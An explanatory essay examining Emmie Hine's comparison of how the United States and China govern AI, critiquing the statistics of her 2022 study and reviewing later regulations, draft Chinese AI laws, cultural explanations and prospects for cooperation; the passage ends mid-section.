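# Emmie Hine on how the United States and China govern AI, and whether they can cooperate

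## Who is Emmie Hine, and what evidence does the comparison rest on?

Emmie Hine is a researcher on Chinese AI governance who since 2021 has compared AI policy in the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI. Her account is less dramatic than the race or clash of civilisations that commentators often describe. She argues that China governs AI to balance economic development with social stability under state direction, while the United States leaves more to the market and binds companies less. She also argues that the two systems are not irreconcilable, though politics makes cooperation hard. She developed this account in a 2022 article with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which also provides its main statistical support, a computer analysis of 48 policy documents in English and Chinese.

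### Career and writings

Hine studied computer science and Chinese as an undergraduate at Williams College and worked for a time as a software engineer in Boston, according to the online magazine ChinaFile. The 2022 article drew on both skills, since many of the Chinese plans exist only in Chinese and the comparison was done with code. Her master's thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute compared the two countries' AI governance policies. She then did a doctorate in law, science and technology at the University of Bologna and KU Leuven in Belgium. Her dissertation dealt mainly with the human rights impacts of extended reality, which includes virtual reality, according to *Emmie Hine*, a Just Security author page from that period.

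Hine was then a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, where she is still a policy fellow. By June 2026 she had moved to the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. There she writes the China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly digest of Chinese government filings, technical standards, laboratory releases and industry news. Her current employer therefore promotes the kind of cooperation she argues for, but she wrote her case for it before she took the job, and the latest of those writings lists Yale as her affiliation.

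Hine wrote her first comparisons as part of a team. *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which lists her third of seven authors, compares the European Union with the United States, and a companion article by much the same team compares the EU with China. Hine and Floridi (2022) compared the United States with China in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*. Hine's solo paper *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen* (2024) updates that comparison and argues that a human rights framework could accommodate both systems. Two pieces from 2025 respond to the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Hine wrote *AI’s Great Power Paradox* alone for a general readership, and Australian Outlook published it in August. *Winning the AI Race?* (Hine and Floridi, 2025) is a report in a legal journal from September. Hine's undated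 solo essay *China’s Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push* covers China's promotion of AI ethics abroad and the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road programme of infrastructure and technology projects in other countries.

### Terms

AI governance means the laws, standards, plans and voluntary commitments that steer how AI is developed and used. Roberts and colleagues define it more broadly, as all the ways public and private institutions, and individuals, exercise authority over AI. Both definitions include many measures that nobody can enforce.

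A binding rule is narrower because it must have legal force and carry a penalty for breach, so principles, guidelines and company promises do not qualify. In 2021, the EU had ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by a group of 52 experts, which developers could follow or ignore. The European Commission had also drafted an AI Act with fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover or 30 million euros, but it would bind companies only once the EU's legislators had passed it.

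The third term, Good AI Society, comes from Cath and colleagues' earlier comparison of American, European and British strategies. It means the desirable society with AI that a government's policy documents imply, including who is meant to benefit. Officials seldom describe this society explicitly, so a researcher has to infer it from what the documents stress and leave out. Hine and Floridi used word counts to make that inference less dependent on one reader's impression.

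### The documents and the method

The American half of the corpus has 16 documents from three administrations. Three date from Barack Obama's presidency, ten from Donald Trump's first term, and one, a bill in Congress, from Joe Biden's presidency. The other two, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and its executive summary, span the Trump and Biden administrations. The documents include executive orders, a House resolution, a Defense Department strategy, and a White House study of automation and jobs.

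The Chinese evidence includes four national documents. The New Generation AI Development Plan (AIDP), the 2017 national strategy, sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and the Three-Year Action Plan of the same year turns part of it into targets for industry. The other two are a 2018 white paper on technical standards and excerpts from the 2021 Five-Year Plan. Hine and Floridi added 28 plans by provinces, autonomous regions and cities. They looked for the provincial plans by searching Google for each province's name with the Chinese phrase for "new-generation artificial intelligence", and came across most of the lower-level plans by chance in the same searches.

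Next came the extraction of plain text, and for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, a program that splits sentences into words. Hine and Floridi then scored each word by a measure called tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The idea is that a word matters to a text if it is frequent there and uncommon elsewhere. In its simplest form the calculation is

tf-idf = (the word's share of the text) × ln(number of texts in the corpus ÷ number of texts that contain the word)

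where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a policy document. If one in ten texts in the corpus use it, the score is 0.01 × ln(10), or about 0.023. If nine in ten use it, the score is 0.01 × ln(10/9), or about 0.001. The word is equally frequent in the document in both cases, yet it scores some twenty times higher in the first. A word that every text contains scores zero.

The result therefore depends on the background corpus, but the article specifies neither that corpus nor the exact variant of the formula. Hine and Floridi also used different software for English and Chinese, which would make the raw scores hard to compare between the two languages. They mostly avoided this problem by working with ranks, taking the twenty highest-scoring words from each document.

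Hine and Floridi also used a Google tool to give each document one score for how positive or negative it was and another for how much emotional content it had. A text-matching program compared each local plan with the national Action Plan and flagged any passage in which at least 70% of the characters matched. Finally, they tested whether particular words in the American documents had become more or less common from one administration to the next. They did not run this test for China because the Communist Party had governed throughout.

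### Breadth of focus

The top-twenty lists gave these results:

| | American documents | Chinese national documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 16 | 4 |
| Distinct words across all the lists | 206 | 53 |
| Distinct words per document | 12.9 | 13.25 |
| Documents needed to reach 75% | 12 | 3 |
| Words that reach 75% | 0 | 7 |

Hine and Floridi concluded that the American documents have a broader focus and the Chinese ones a more consistent one. The totals of 206 and 53 words do not establish the broader American focus, because the American set has four times as many documents and, as Hine and Floridi acknowledge, the averages per document are nearly equal. But each document added to a set tends to repeat words that are already there, so the average should fall as the set grows. The American set still averages about 13 new words per document, so it is probably the more varied of the two.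 Drawing many random groups of four American documents and counting the distinct words in each would settle the question, but the article does not report such a test.

The seven shared words are weaker evidence than they look, because appearing in three of four Chinese documents is much easier than appearing in twelve of sixteen American ones. If a word had an even chance of making each document's list, independently of the others, it would reach at least three lists out of four about 31% of the time, but at least twelve out of sixteen only about 4% of the time. Chance alone would favour the Chinese set by roughly eight to one. The documents are also not independent. The Action Plan exists to carry out the AIDP, so the two ought to share vocabulary, whereas a study of the job market and a Pentagon strategy have less reason to.

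China's few national documents share some vocabulary, in which "innovation" and words for applying technology are prominent. But the numbers do not establish that Chinese policy as a whole is more coherent than American policy.

The sentiment results call for similar care. Hine and Floridi found the Chinese national documents largely positive, and the American ones more balanced between positive and negative and more densely emotional. They published their code but report no scores, so a reader cannot judge the size of the gap. Genre may explain part of it, since a government writing a development plan promises progress, while a commission that wants the government to act has reason to stress the dangers.

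### Mentions of the rival

By the article's count, China appears 205 times in the full report of the National Security Commission, a body that Congress set up to advise on AI and national defence. Of the four Chinese national documents, only the standards white paper mentions America. It does so eight times, usually alongside the EU or Japan, or in a list of institutions that work on standards. Two of the 28 local plans also mention America, but only in the names of a medical centre in Cleveland and of Utah State University.

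Much of the difference between the commission's 205 mentions of China and the white paper's eight mentions of America arises because the commission's report is far longer. Mentions of China make up 0.081% of the words in the commission's report, and mentions of America make up 0.025% of those in the white paper. Adjusted for length, the ratio is about three to one rather than twenty-six to one, and even that is rough because Chinese and English divide into words differently. Obama's report on automation mentions China three times, or 0.013% of its text, which is about half the rate at which the white paper mentions America.

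The choice of documents matters more, because the American set includes a Defense Department strategy along with the commission's report and summary, while the Chinese national set has no defence document. A security commission is expected to discuss foreign rivals, but a white paper on technical standards has little reason to. Hine and Floridi observe that the Trump-era documents stopped short of naming China as the competitor, which suggests that how openly rivalry appears in a document depends a lot on the kind of document it is. A fair test would compare the commission's report with Chinese military writing on AI, or leave defence out on both sides.

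Counting mentions is an imperfect way to measure rivalry, as Hine's later work shows. In Australian Outlook, she found only three substantive references to China in the Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan, but judged that the whole document was premised on a race with China as the main competitor. A Chinese plan that calls for world leadership could likewise be premised on a race without naming the country to overtake. The count therefore shows a difference in public rhetoric, but not what Chinese leaders intended. By 2021, an official American body was openly describing AI as a contest with China, while China's main civilian plans did not openly describe it as a contest with the United States.

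### Copying in the local plans

The matching program found 544 stretches of at least four characters that local plans share with the national Action Plan. Hine and Floridi discarded 126 that were the phrase "by 2020", leaving 418, or about 15 per local plan. Four Chinese characters often make up no more than two words, so many of the matches are section headings and stock political phrases. But Shenzhen and Nansha both copied a whole section on healthcare research, and Guangzhou and Hubei did the same with one on building new industrial ecosystems.

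The search method probably raised the total somewhat, because "new-generation artificial intelligence" is the national plan's own phrase, and searching for it tends to find local plans that already echo the national one. But the long copied passages are hard to dismiss, even if the sample is unrepresentative. The best-supported quantitative finding is that local officials wrote with the central text, or something derived from it, in front of them.

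It is harder to tell whether the provinces meant what they copied. Hine and Floridi suggest that the plans may have been partly a box-ticking exercise to show loyalty to the Party. They don't go further than that, which seems right, since an official who sincerely wants to carry out a national plan may also copy it. Results would be better evidence than wording, but follow-up reports are scarce, and the few that Hine and Floridi found are mixed. Hunan appears to have reached its target for the size of its AI industry a year early, while Heilongjiang, which is poorer, was probably going to miss its target.

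### Changes between American administrations

Hine and Floridi compared the Obama administration's plan for AI research with two Trump-era documents that built on it. The words "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" were significantly more common in both later texts, while several technical terms were less common. They also compared a Trump executive order with two congressional documents from the same years, and found more ethics-related vocabulary in the congressional documents.

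Here the comparison is better matched, since the later research documents descend from the earlier one and share its language and broad purpose. The statistical evidence is weaker than the word "significant" implies. The article's word list has about 95 entries, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce around five significant results by chance. Hine and Floridi mention no correction for this. A pattern that recurs in both Trump documents is less likely to be an accident, and it fits what the documents plainly say. We can learn little about Biden from the word counts, because his administration is represented by one bill and a share in a commission that began its work under Trump.

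None of these measurements shows which rules are binding. A tf-idf score is calculated the same way for a statute, a draft bill and a statement of aspirations, and it doesn't reflect whether a company that ignores the text will pay a fine. Hine's claim that the United States binds companies less than China does must therefore rest on a reading of the policies themselves and, for anything after 2021, on documents outside this corpus.

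## How do the two countries govern AI differently, on Hine's account?

In Hine and Floridi's reading, American administrations of both parties let companies lead and step in where the market falls short. The Chinese government sets a direction, enlists companies and local officials to follow it, and regulates when it sees a threat to social stability. Events since 2022 have mostly supported this contrast at the national level, but it fits less well when American states are included, and Chinese rules are less burdensome than their number suggests.

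### American policy from Obama to Trump's second term

American AI policy began in the last months of Obama's presidency, with two reports in October 2016 and a third in December. One of them, a research plan, gave the private sector the lead and left government the work that wasn't profitable enough for companies to pursue. All three reports stressed diversity among the people who build AI and the people it serves. Hine and Floridi praise that emphasis, but the reports came too late for the administration to act on much of it.

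Trump's first administration did little about AI for two years because it believed the technology would do best without interference. In May 2018 a White House summit with industry called for removing "overly burdensome" regulations. About three weeks later Defense Secretary Jim Mattis sent Trump a memo urging a national strategy and arguing that the country was not keeping pace with China and others. In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which set up the American AI Initiative. Hine and Floridi suspect that the memo and the order are connected but don't claim to have shown it.

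Trump's first order called for AI that reflects "American values", but nobody settled what those were. The initiative's website listed privacy among them, the order treated privacy as something separate, and a 2020 progress report included it again. Trump's second order, 13960 of December 2020, set out principles for "trustworthy" AI, though that word appears only in its title. It told federal agencies to follow the principles "to the extent practicable". Hine and Floridi contrast these principles with those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which the United States had endorsed and which base trust on respect for human rights. The order aimed to make people trust AI enough to use it. Because it governed the government's own use of AI, it placed no direct duty on companies.

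Hine and Floridi see AI policy under Biden turning into an open contest of values with China. Much of their evidence comes from the National Security Commission's final report of March 2021, which calls for America to embrace a "values competition". The report is weak evidence of his administration's views, since the commission did most of its work before he took office. His own actions are better evidence. He kept many of Trump's export bans on Chinese technology companies, and his officials relaunched the government's AI website with a fuller definition of American values, including civil rights and privacy. In Australian Outlook, Hine interprets his later measures, including Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", as an attempt to revive some of Obama's commitments while keeping a policy aimed at countering China.

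Trump's second administration dropped those commitments. But Hine and Floridi argue in their 2025 report that its AI Action Plan, published that July, continues a strategy of American leadership shared by several administrations. The plan's three pillars of faster innovation, more infrastructure at home and leadership in AI diplomacy all largely repeat earlier efforts. Hine and Floridi find the culture-war content new. The plan and its accompanying orders demand "ideologically neutral" AI systems and remove diversity, equity and inclusion from federal AI frameworks.

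China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the same period as a decisive shift from governance to deregulation within a single year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Trump kept Biden's aim of staying ahead of China but changed the means. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. That revocation matters more than the shared aim when comparing how tightly the two countries regulate their companies.

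### Chinese policy: national goals and local competition

China's efforts began in earnest after 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AIDP in 2017. Under the plan, China's AI was to keep pace with the most advanced elsewhere by 2020. China was to achieve major breakthroughs and have regulations in place by 2025, and to lead the world and become its "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030. Hine and Floridi describe the plan as a wish list of hundreds of applications with little detail on how to achieve them. One of its basic principles is that the market should be dominant, which resembles the American approach, but the government is also supposed to plan, guide and regulate that market.

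In China, much of the work fell to provinces and cities. Hine and Floridi describe this arrangement as fragmented authoritarianism, a political science term for a system in which the central government sets goals while ministries and local governments share power and compete to carry them out. The system rewards local politicians for economic performance, so they have a reason to experiment, and the central government can spread whatever works.

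It can also produce waste. Regional targets for the AI industry in 2020 totalled more than double the national target of 150 billion yuan, although the core industry had reached only an estimated 57 billion in 2019. Hefei put 5 billion yuan into a "China Speech Valley" for voice technology, a large bet on one speciality. Poorer provinces also set high targets, but the money went elsewhere. In one alliance of government and industry, 71% of projects were in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

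This competition takes place within limits set by the need for social stability. The 2021 Five-Year Plan repeats a slogan from a 2011 economic conference, which Hine and Floridi translate as "within stability, seek progress". They think the Chinese wording places progress inside stability, whereas another English version, in which China seeks progress "while maintaining stability", treats the two aims as parallel. Their reading relies heavily on one character, and a slogan doesn't show what officials do when the aims conflict. The state's treatment of people whom the Party regards as a threat is clearer evidence. Hine and Floridi point to the Uighurs of Xinjiang, whom the state uses AI to profile and detain, and conclude that China is explicitly not developing AI for them.

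Regulation followed the same priority. In August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for recommendation algorithms, which select what users see. The draft barred services from upsetting social order and from encouraging addiction or "high-value consumption". Hine and Floridi call this paternalistic, which seems fair, though parents in many countries would welcome a rule against addictive feeds.

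### Deepfakes as a test of the argument

The CAC published draft rules on deepfakes in January 2022, putting China ahead of the United States and the EU in regulating them. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the draft would make platforms more responsible for preserving stability and could limit online freedoms. They saw the draft as a sign that the Party was ready to protect itself against the particular threats of new technology.

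Officials can't check every video before it spreads, but they can hold the platform responsible afterwards. If a platform risks punishment for leaving up a harmful video and risks nothing for deleting a harmless one, it will tend to delete too much, which may include satire that no rule prohibits.

China's final rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Mollman (2023) reported in *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?* that they require labels on deepfakes and prohibit those that the authorities deem harmful to national security or the economy. Hine notes in her essay on China's ethics push that large American companies agreed to label AI-generated content voluntarily, while Chinese law required it, and that both governments hoped to counter disinformation. This is probably the clearest example of her contrast, because the measure and the purpose are nearly the same and only the legal force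 differs.

The motive behind the Chinese rules is harder to establish. Any government might want labels on fake video, and the rules also protect individuals, for instance by requiring consent from a person whose face or voice someone edits. But they also ban whatever harms national security or the economy, which puts the state's interests first and lets officials decide what counts as harm. The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. American regulation of deepfakes is therefore no longer only voluntary, but it is much narrower than China's because it protects identifiable victims.

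### Central rules, and how heavy they are

China issued more rules after the release of ChatGPT, including rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. That year it also drafted facial recognition rules that would require companies to obtain people's consent and offer alternatives where feasible. The Diplomat (2023) interpreted the draft as a response to both public criticism and official concern, but expected some AI-enabled state surveillance to persist.

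In her 2024 paper Hine described China as centralising both the development and the regulation of AI. A year later, in Australian Outlook, she wrote that the early fragmented authoritarianism had given way to a more centralised approach, with separate laws for particular technologies. She is right that the important rules now come from Beijing, but authority there is still divided among agencies. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified the CAC as the leading regulator but thought its position might weaken as rules moved beyond its speciality, online content. In April 2026 the CAC had to issue rules on AI companions jointly with four other agencies, and the industry ministry issued rules on ethics review with nine other bodies. Local experiments also continue. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe local pilot projects in self-driving cars and financial AI that fed into national standards.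 Fragmented authoritarianism looks weaker than it was in 2017, but it persists.

The companion rules, in force since 15 July 2026, are a good recent example of the balance between growth and stability. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final text with the draft of December 2025. (Hine is an affiliate of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China.) The regulators narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over when, for example, a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and replaced it with a looser duty to intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact. But they tightened the rules for minors, completely banning virtual partners and family members for them.

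A company that breaks these rules may have to suspend its service. The fines are small for a large technology company. According to the University of Cologne, they range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and can reach 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and someone is harmed.

Zhang (2024), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, objects more broadly that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mostly signal to industry that the state wants growth. The softened companion rules partly support this. But IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that some major Chinese platforms have suspended their role-play characters because of the compliance requirements, which companies would be unlikely to do if the rules were mainly encouragement. The better conclusion is that China's rules are binding but vary greatly in how much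 they demand.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China's policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how its leaders judge the country's technology and economy. Hine's 2022 article drew on documents up to 2021, when regulators were tightening control over technology companies. "Balance" is a reasonable word for the long run, but in any given year policy may strongly favor control or growth.

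Chinese companies face some pressure for stability even where no AI rule applies. *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 ChinaFile conversation among specialists including Hine, describes a court case in Hangzhou. A company had decided that AI could do much of a quality-control supervisor's job, offered him a lower-paid post and dismissed him when he refused it. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case in Beijing, an arbitration commission held that adopting AI was a voluntary business decision, so the employer could not treat it as an event beyond its control.

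### Three scholars' drafts of an AI law

China has many AI rules but no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a targeted rule for each technology or risk as it appears. The CAC defended the practice in June 2026 as "small, fast, and flexible", according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026).

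Chinese legal scholars have nonetheless been drafting a comprehensive AI law. One entry in the ChinaFile conversation compares three drafts: the Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a draft from the China University of Political Science and Law, and a "basic law" from Nanjing University. None of them is an official government draft or has legal effect.

The drafts differ most on who is liable when AI causes harm. Under the Political Science and Law draft, the provider of a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) is fully liable alongside downstream companies if it knew, or should have known, of the misuse. The Academy's draft reverses the burden of proof, so a provider would have to show it was not at fault. The Nanjing draft would divide liability among developers, providers, deployers and users according to fault, control and contribution to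 the harm. Reversing the burden of proof would probably help victims most, since an injured user can seldom examine how the system works.

On copyright, the Political Science and Law draft would let developers train on works they had obtained legally if the use did not unreasonably harm the rights holders. The Academy's draft would create a statutory licence that let developers use published works without permission but required them to pay, and authors could opt out. Open-source developers would pay nothing.

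The Academy's draft would also require systems for whistleblowers and set a penalty of at least twelve months' wages for a company that retaliates against a whistleblower. Providers of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, would have to let users withdraw authorisation and stop the agent, and users would have to exercise reasonable control. The Political Science and Law group has so far concentrated on privacy, and in 2025 it recommended that agents keep personal information on the user's device.

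Wang and colleagues characterise the Academy's draft as centralised and precautionary, and the Political Science and Law draft as more flexible, with tiers of regulation. The Nanjing draft, which appeared in April 2026, is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and leaves the detail to later rules. According to Concordia AI, it would limit the state's own use of AI and ban large-scale unlawful surveillance. The ban would still permit surveillance that the law authorises.

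Scholars' drafts have influenced Chinese law before. A team under Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University drafted a personal information law in 2019, and the law China adopted in 2021 is somewhat similar. This time, a complete AI law looks less likely. Concordia AI notes two articles in state media in April 2026 that opposed unified legislation as too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Individual provisions could still appear in narrower rules, as predicted in the ChinaFile entry.

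### American legislation and the case for convergence

In 2024 Hine wrote that the United States was "slowly moving towards concrete legislation" after years of self-regulation by industry. That forecast now looks wrong at the federal level. Trump's return brought deregulation, and his administration reconsidered only after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for cybersecurity to release publicly. ChinaFile reports that this led to an executive order providing for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model is deployed. In China, by contrast, a company that launches an AI companion must undergo a security assessment.

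The forecast looks much better at the state level. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, over thirty times the highest fine in China's rules on AI companions. The two laws address different harms, but it is no longer true that America binds its companies less than China does for every kind of rule. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

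Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, focuses on this division of power. Wu finds that American states lead on AI regulation while the federal government plays a smaller role, and that Chinese local governments still play a pivotal part in testing and carrying out policy, even though China's system is more centralised. Both countries show signs of partly converging on fragmented rules, which Wu attributes to industry self-governance, with technology companies in both countries increasingly acting as co-regulators.

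Chen and Xu (2025), in *State, Society, and Market*, also challenge the image of a commanding Chinese state, arguing that the state, companies and society make China's AI rules together. Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, reports that Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo's book *Governing Digital China* similarly presents companies such as Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state.

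Hine's account already allows for much of this. In 2022 Hine and Floridi argued that Chinese AI policy is not purely top-down. They described how the government gives chosen companies extra support and preferential access to public data, and in return expects them to lead development and coordinate standards. They also found that officials and state-owned firms were over-represented among the leaders of the national AI industry alliance, but that its projects leaned towards business software, which suited the companies. They say much less about the public, and Chen and Xu add to their account there.

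Wu's argument exposes a larger gap in Hine and Floridi's coverage of the United States. They studied China's local plans but no documents from American states, which have since produced some of the country's strictest AI rules.

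## Why does Hine think they differ, and can their values be reconciled?

In their 2022 article, Hine and Floridi trace the two countries' policies to old beliefs about work, technology and authority. They link the American preference for markets to a Protestant work ethic and national pride in technology, and the Chinese concern with stability to Confucian harmony. They also argue that the two traditions have enough in common to support shared values. The cultural explanation is the weakest part of Hine's account, because interests and institutions explain most of the same facts. The argument for reconciliation could still hold without that explanation, but China's treatment of the Uighurs is a harder problem for it.

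### The argument from two traditions

The American half starts with the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in the early twentieth century that ascetic Protestants took hard work and worldly success as signs that God had saved them. The devotion to work and profit outlasted the religious motive. Hine and Floridi add the historian David Nye's idea of the technological sublime, the awe Americans have felt at feats of engineering and their belief that such feats prove the nation's greatness.

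The belief that progress comes from individual effort favours light regulation, because it implies that the government should leave innovators alone. The belief that technology proves the nation's worth implies that America must lead in AI. Hine and Floridi find both attitudes in all three administrations they studied. They also think the sublime explains why "American values" stayed so vague under Trump, since a slogan meant to rally national pride doesn't have to guide conduct.

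Confucians seek harmony through five relationships, most of them hierarchical, such as those between ruler and subject and between father and son. Hine and Floridi follow the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong in treating harmony as a continuing process of balancing competing claims as circumstances change. The Chinese government lays out a vision of stability and others work towards it, much as a father would traditionally govern a family. On this reading, the paternalism of the draft rules on recommendation algorithms is unsurprising, and the AIDP's goals of disruptive breakthroughs and social stability do not contradict each other, because a Confucian ruler's job is to balance the two.

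Hine and Floridi also point to Chinese surveillance systems, which favour recall over precision: they find more of the wanted people, but also flag more innocent ones. If a city contains 100 wanted people, and a system finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 900 others, its recall is 90% but its precision is only about 9%. A government that puts society before the individual will accept that trade-off more readily, but so will any government with strong police and weak courts, whatever its philosophy.

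### Does culture explain the difference?

The most direct evidence for Confucian influence is the word "harmony" (和谐, *hexie*), which appears in two of the three sets of AI ethics principles that Chinese government institutions had approved by 2021. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, says most ethical issues in Chinese public-sector AI are not unique to China, but singles out harmony as an exception. Hine and Floridi also break the word's two characters into components, "grain" and "mouth" in the first and "speech" and "all" in the second. They take these to imply that harmony requires people to agree in what they say. But "grain" and "all" mainly indicate how the characters sound, so the breakdown adds little evidence.

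The word "harmony" has also lost prominence. In 2022 Hine and Floridi wrote that China's Ethical Norms of September 2021 repeat "harmony and friendliness", a principle from 2019. In her later essay, Hine wrote that the Norms replaced that phrase with "enhance human well-being", which is much closer to the OECD's wording. Both descriptions are partly right, because "enhance human well-being" is the heading of the first norm, but the text below it still includes harmony and friendliness between humans and machines as an aim. Chinese scientists still use the word more broadly. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance* that AI threatens the harmony of all societies. But if Confucian harmony were driving policy, it would be odd for officials to demote the term in the same year that regulators tightened their control over technology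 companies.

A further difficulty is that the Party campaigned against Confucius in the 1970s and adopted "harmonious society" as a slogan only in the 2000s, under Hu Jintao. Chinese leaders may have chosen the language of harmony because it suited a policy they already wanted.

Hine and Floridi concede much of this. They write that China's government is not a "monolithic embodiment of Confucianism", since Confucians looked inward while the Party wants to lead the world in AI. They also say that mass surveillance and social credit scoring, which rates people's or companies' conduct, reflect a desire to maintain autocratic rule more than a wish for a stable society. These are large concessions, because surveillance is one of the things an account of Chinese AI policy most needs to explain, and here they explain it by the regime's interests.

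*State, Society, and Market* criticises the habit of explaining all of China's AI governance by the Party's wish to survive, because this neglects the values of Chinese society. One of its case studies is the protection of minors, which many parents would want under any regime. But popular values are not uniformly Confucian. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* finds that scholars, journalists and technology companies on WeChat put more weight on the role of government, while members of the general public on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, put more on people's own responsibility. One would expect the opposite if paternal government rested on a belief that ordinary people held more strongly than the elite.

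Much of the rest can be explained more simply. One contributor to the ChinaFile conversation points out that each country has approached generative AI the way it had regulated the internet. China already had many rules for controlling information and regulating the market, while the United States had left most problems to companies, lawsuits and existing agencies. Officials tend to reuse the laws and agencies they have, which alone would produce much of the difference.

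Market structure also matters. Judging by Wu's argument about industry self-governance, companies with the data and the engineers can shape the rules in either system. *Governing Digital China* traces part of the Chinese firms' influence to their users, who voluntarily produced the data that made the firms useful to the state. At the local level, resources seem to matter more than national tradition. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* finds that places with similar capacities adopt similar AI strategies. Montana and Qinghai, for example, both lack a strong industrial and research base and have modest, cautious policies.

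Hine and Floridi look to history because, they argue, commentators who see a clash of civilisations rely mostly on present politics and so project a temporary situation into the future. They want an explanation that covers earlier political and economic developments and helps anticipate what may come next. Their complaint is fair for much writing on the "AI race". But a tradition that changes over centuries can't explain why American policy changed direction in 2017, 2021 and 2025, or why Chinese regulators tighten in one year and relax in another. Singer and Sheehan's cycle of control and growth explains the timing better.

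Comparing only two countries also can't separate the effect of culture from that of everything else that differs between them. Other countries provide a little more evidence. The Netherlands has a strong Calvinist tradition but is bound by the EU's AI Act, and South Korea and Taiwan have a deep Confucian heritage but are democracies. Heritage therefore doesn't determine how a country governs AI, though it may still have some influence.

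The traditions could also explain opposite policies. *The Linguistic Nature of Normative Judgment in AI Ethics*, a thesis from Hong Kong, compares rules on AI counselling for students. Some American states restrict it, while Chinese guidelines encourage it under supervision. The thesis attributes the Chinese policy to a benevolent government's Confucian duty to promote people's welfare, and the American one to a concern to protect students from deception. If China had restricted AI counselling and America had left it to the market, the same traditions would have explained those policies at least as easily.

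Culture does seem to explain how governments justify their policies. The Party's interest in staying in power explains why it controls information, but not why it calls the result harmony. Similarly, market power gives American companies a reason to resist regulation, but doesn't explain why a politician who takes their side talks about the ingenuity of the American worker. Such language matters in diplomacy because it affects which proposals a government can defend at home. Hine and Floridi give culture a larger role than this, and *Quantitative evaluation of China’s artificial intelligence policies*, a paper from February 2026, credits their article with "revealing" how philosophical and political differences shaped the two countries' strategies. But their article offers an interpretation and does not test it against the alternatives.

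### From a shared aim to value pluralism

Hine and Floridi argue that the two countries' values can be reconciled because the Protestant ethic, which stresses the individual, and Confucianism, which stresses society, are both supposed to benefit "the people". In their view, a country that hoards AI's benefits will provoke conflict with other countries, and that conflict harms the people. It will also build worse AI, because a technology that has to work for everyone needs contributions from many places. So even a government that cares only about a good society at home has reason to count everyone inside its borders as part of the people, and to share the gains with those outside.

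They find support for this in both traditions. The railway and the telephone spread around the world, and America gained more from sharing them than it would have by keeping them to itself. Weber's Protestants believed that God had chosen only some people for salvation, but AI could create enough wealth for everybody to join what Hine and Floridi call the "AI-elect". On the Chinese side, they cite the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who ranked the people above the ruler and held that a lord who endangers society should lose his place. They also cite Confucius's saying that a person of noble character is in harmony with others but does not follow the crowd. Harmony in this sense leaves room for dissent, and they argue that the Party would have a basis for cooperation if it tolerated dissent.

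The last step is value pluralism, also called ethical pluralism, which holds that all cultures share some values but may interpret others differently. Each government would accept more than one way of governing AI as legitimate. The two would then negotiate concrete limits to give the phrase "human values" practical meaning.

This argument is more persuasive as advice than as a prediction. A government that expects a decisive lead may believe it can keep the benefits and deter everyone else. Hine and Floridi also expect AI to reduce competition for resources so much that traditional ideas of geopolitical influence become obsolete, but so far it has created new things to compete for. In Australian Outlook, Hine describes how American dominance in advanced chips and Chinese dominance in rare earth minerals give each side leverage over the other. It is also unclear whether Mencius's ideas help,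 because a ruler whose legitimacy depends on stability has a motive to suppress dissent as well as to tolerate it.

Hine's argument also relies too heavily on the phrase "the people", since two governments can both promise to benefit the people and agree on little beyond the wording. In 2025 she still maintained that benefiting the people was each country's primary goal, but she acknowledged that each defines them narrowly. China claims to mean the global community, yet excludes domestic critics and the Uighurs. The United States currently seems to mean Americans and potentially allied nations.

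### Thin and thick values

Hine's later essay describes this problem better, using the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin and thick values. Thin values are general terms that almost everyone can endorse, such as fairness or safety. Thick values are what those terms mean in a particular place, with its own laws, history and expectations.

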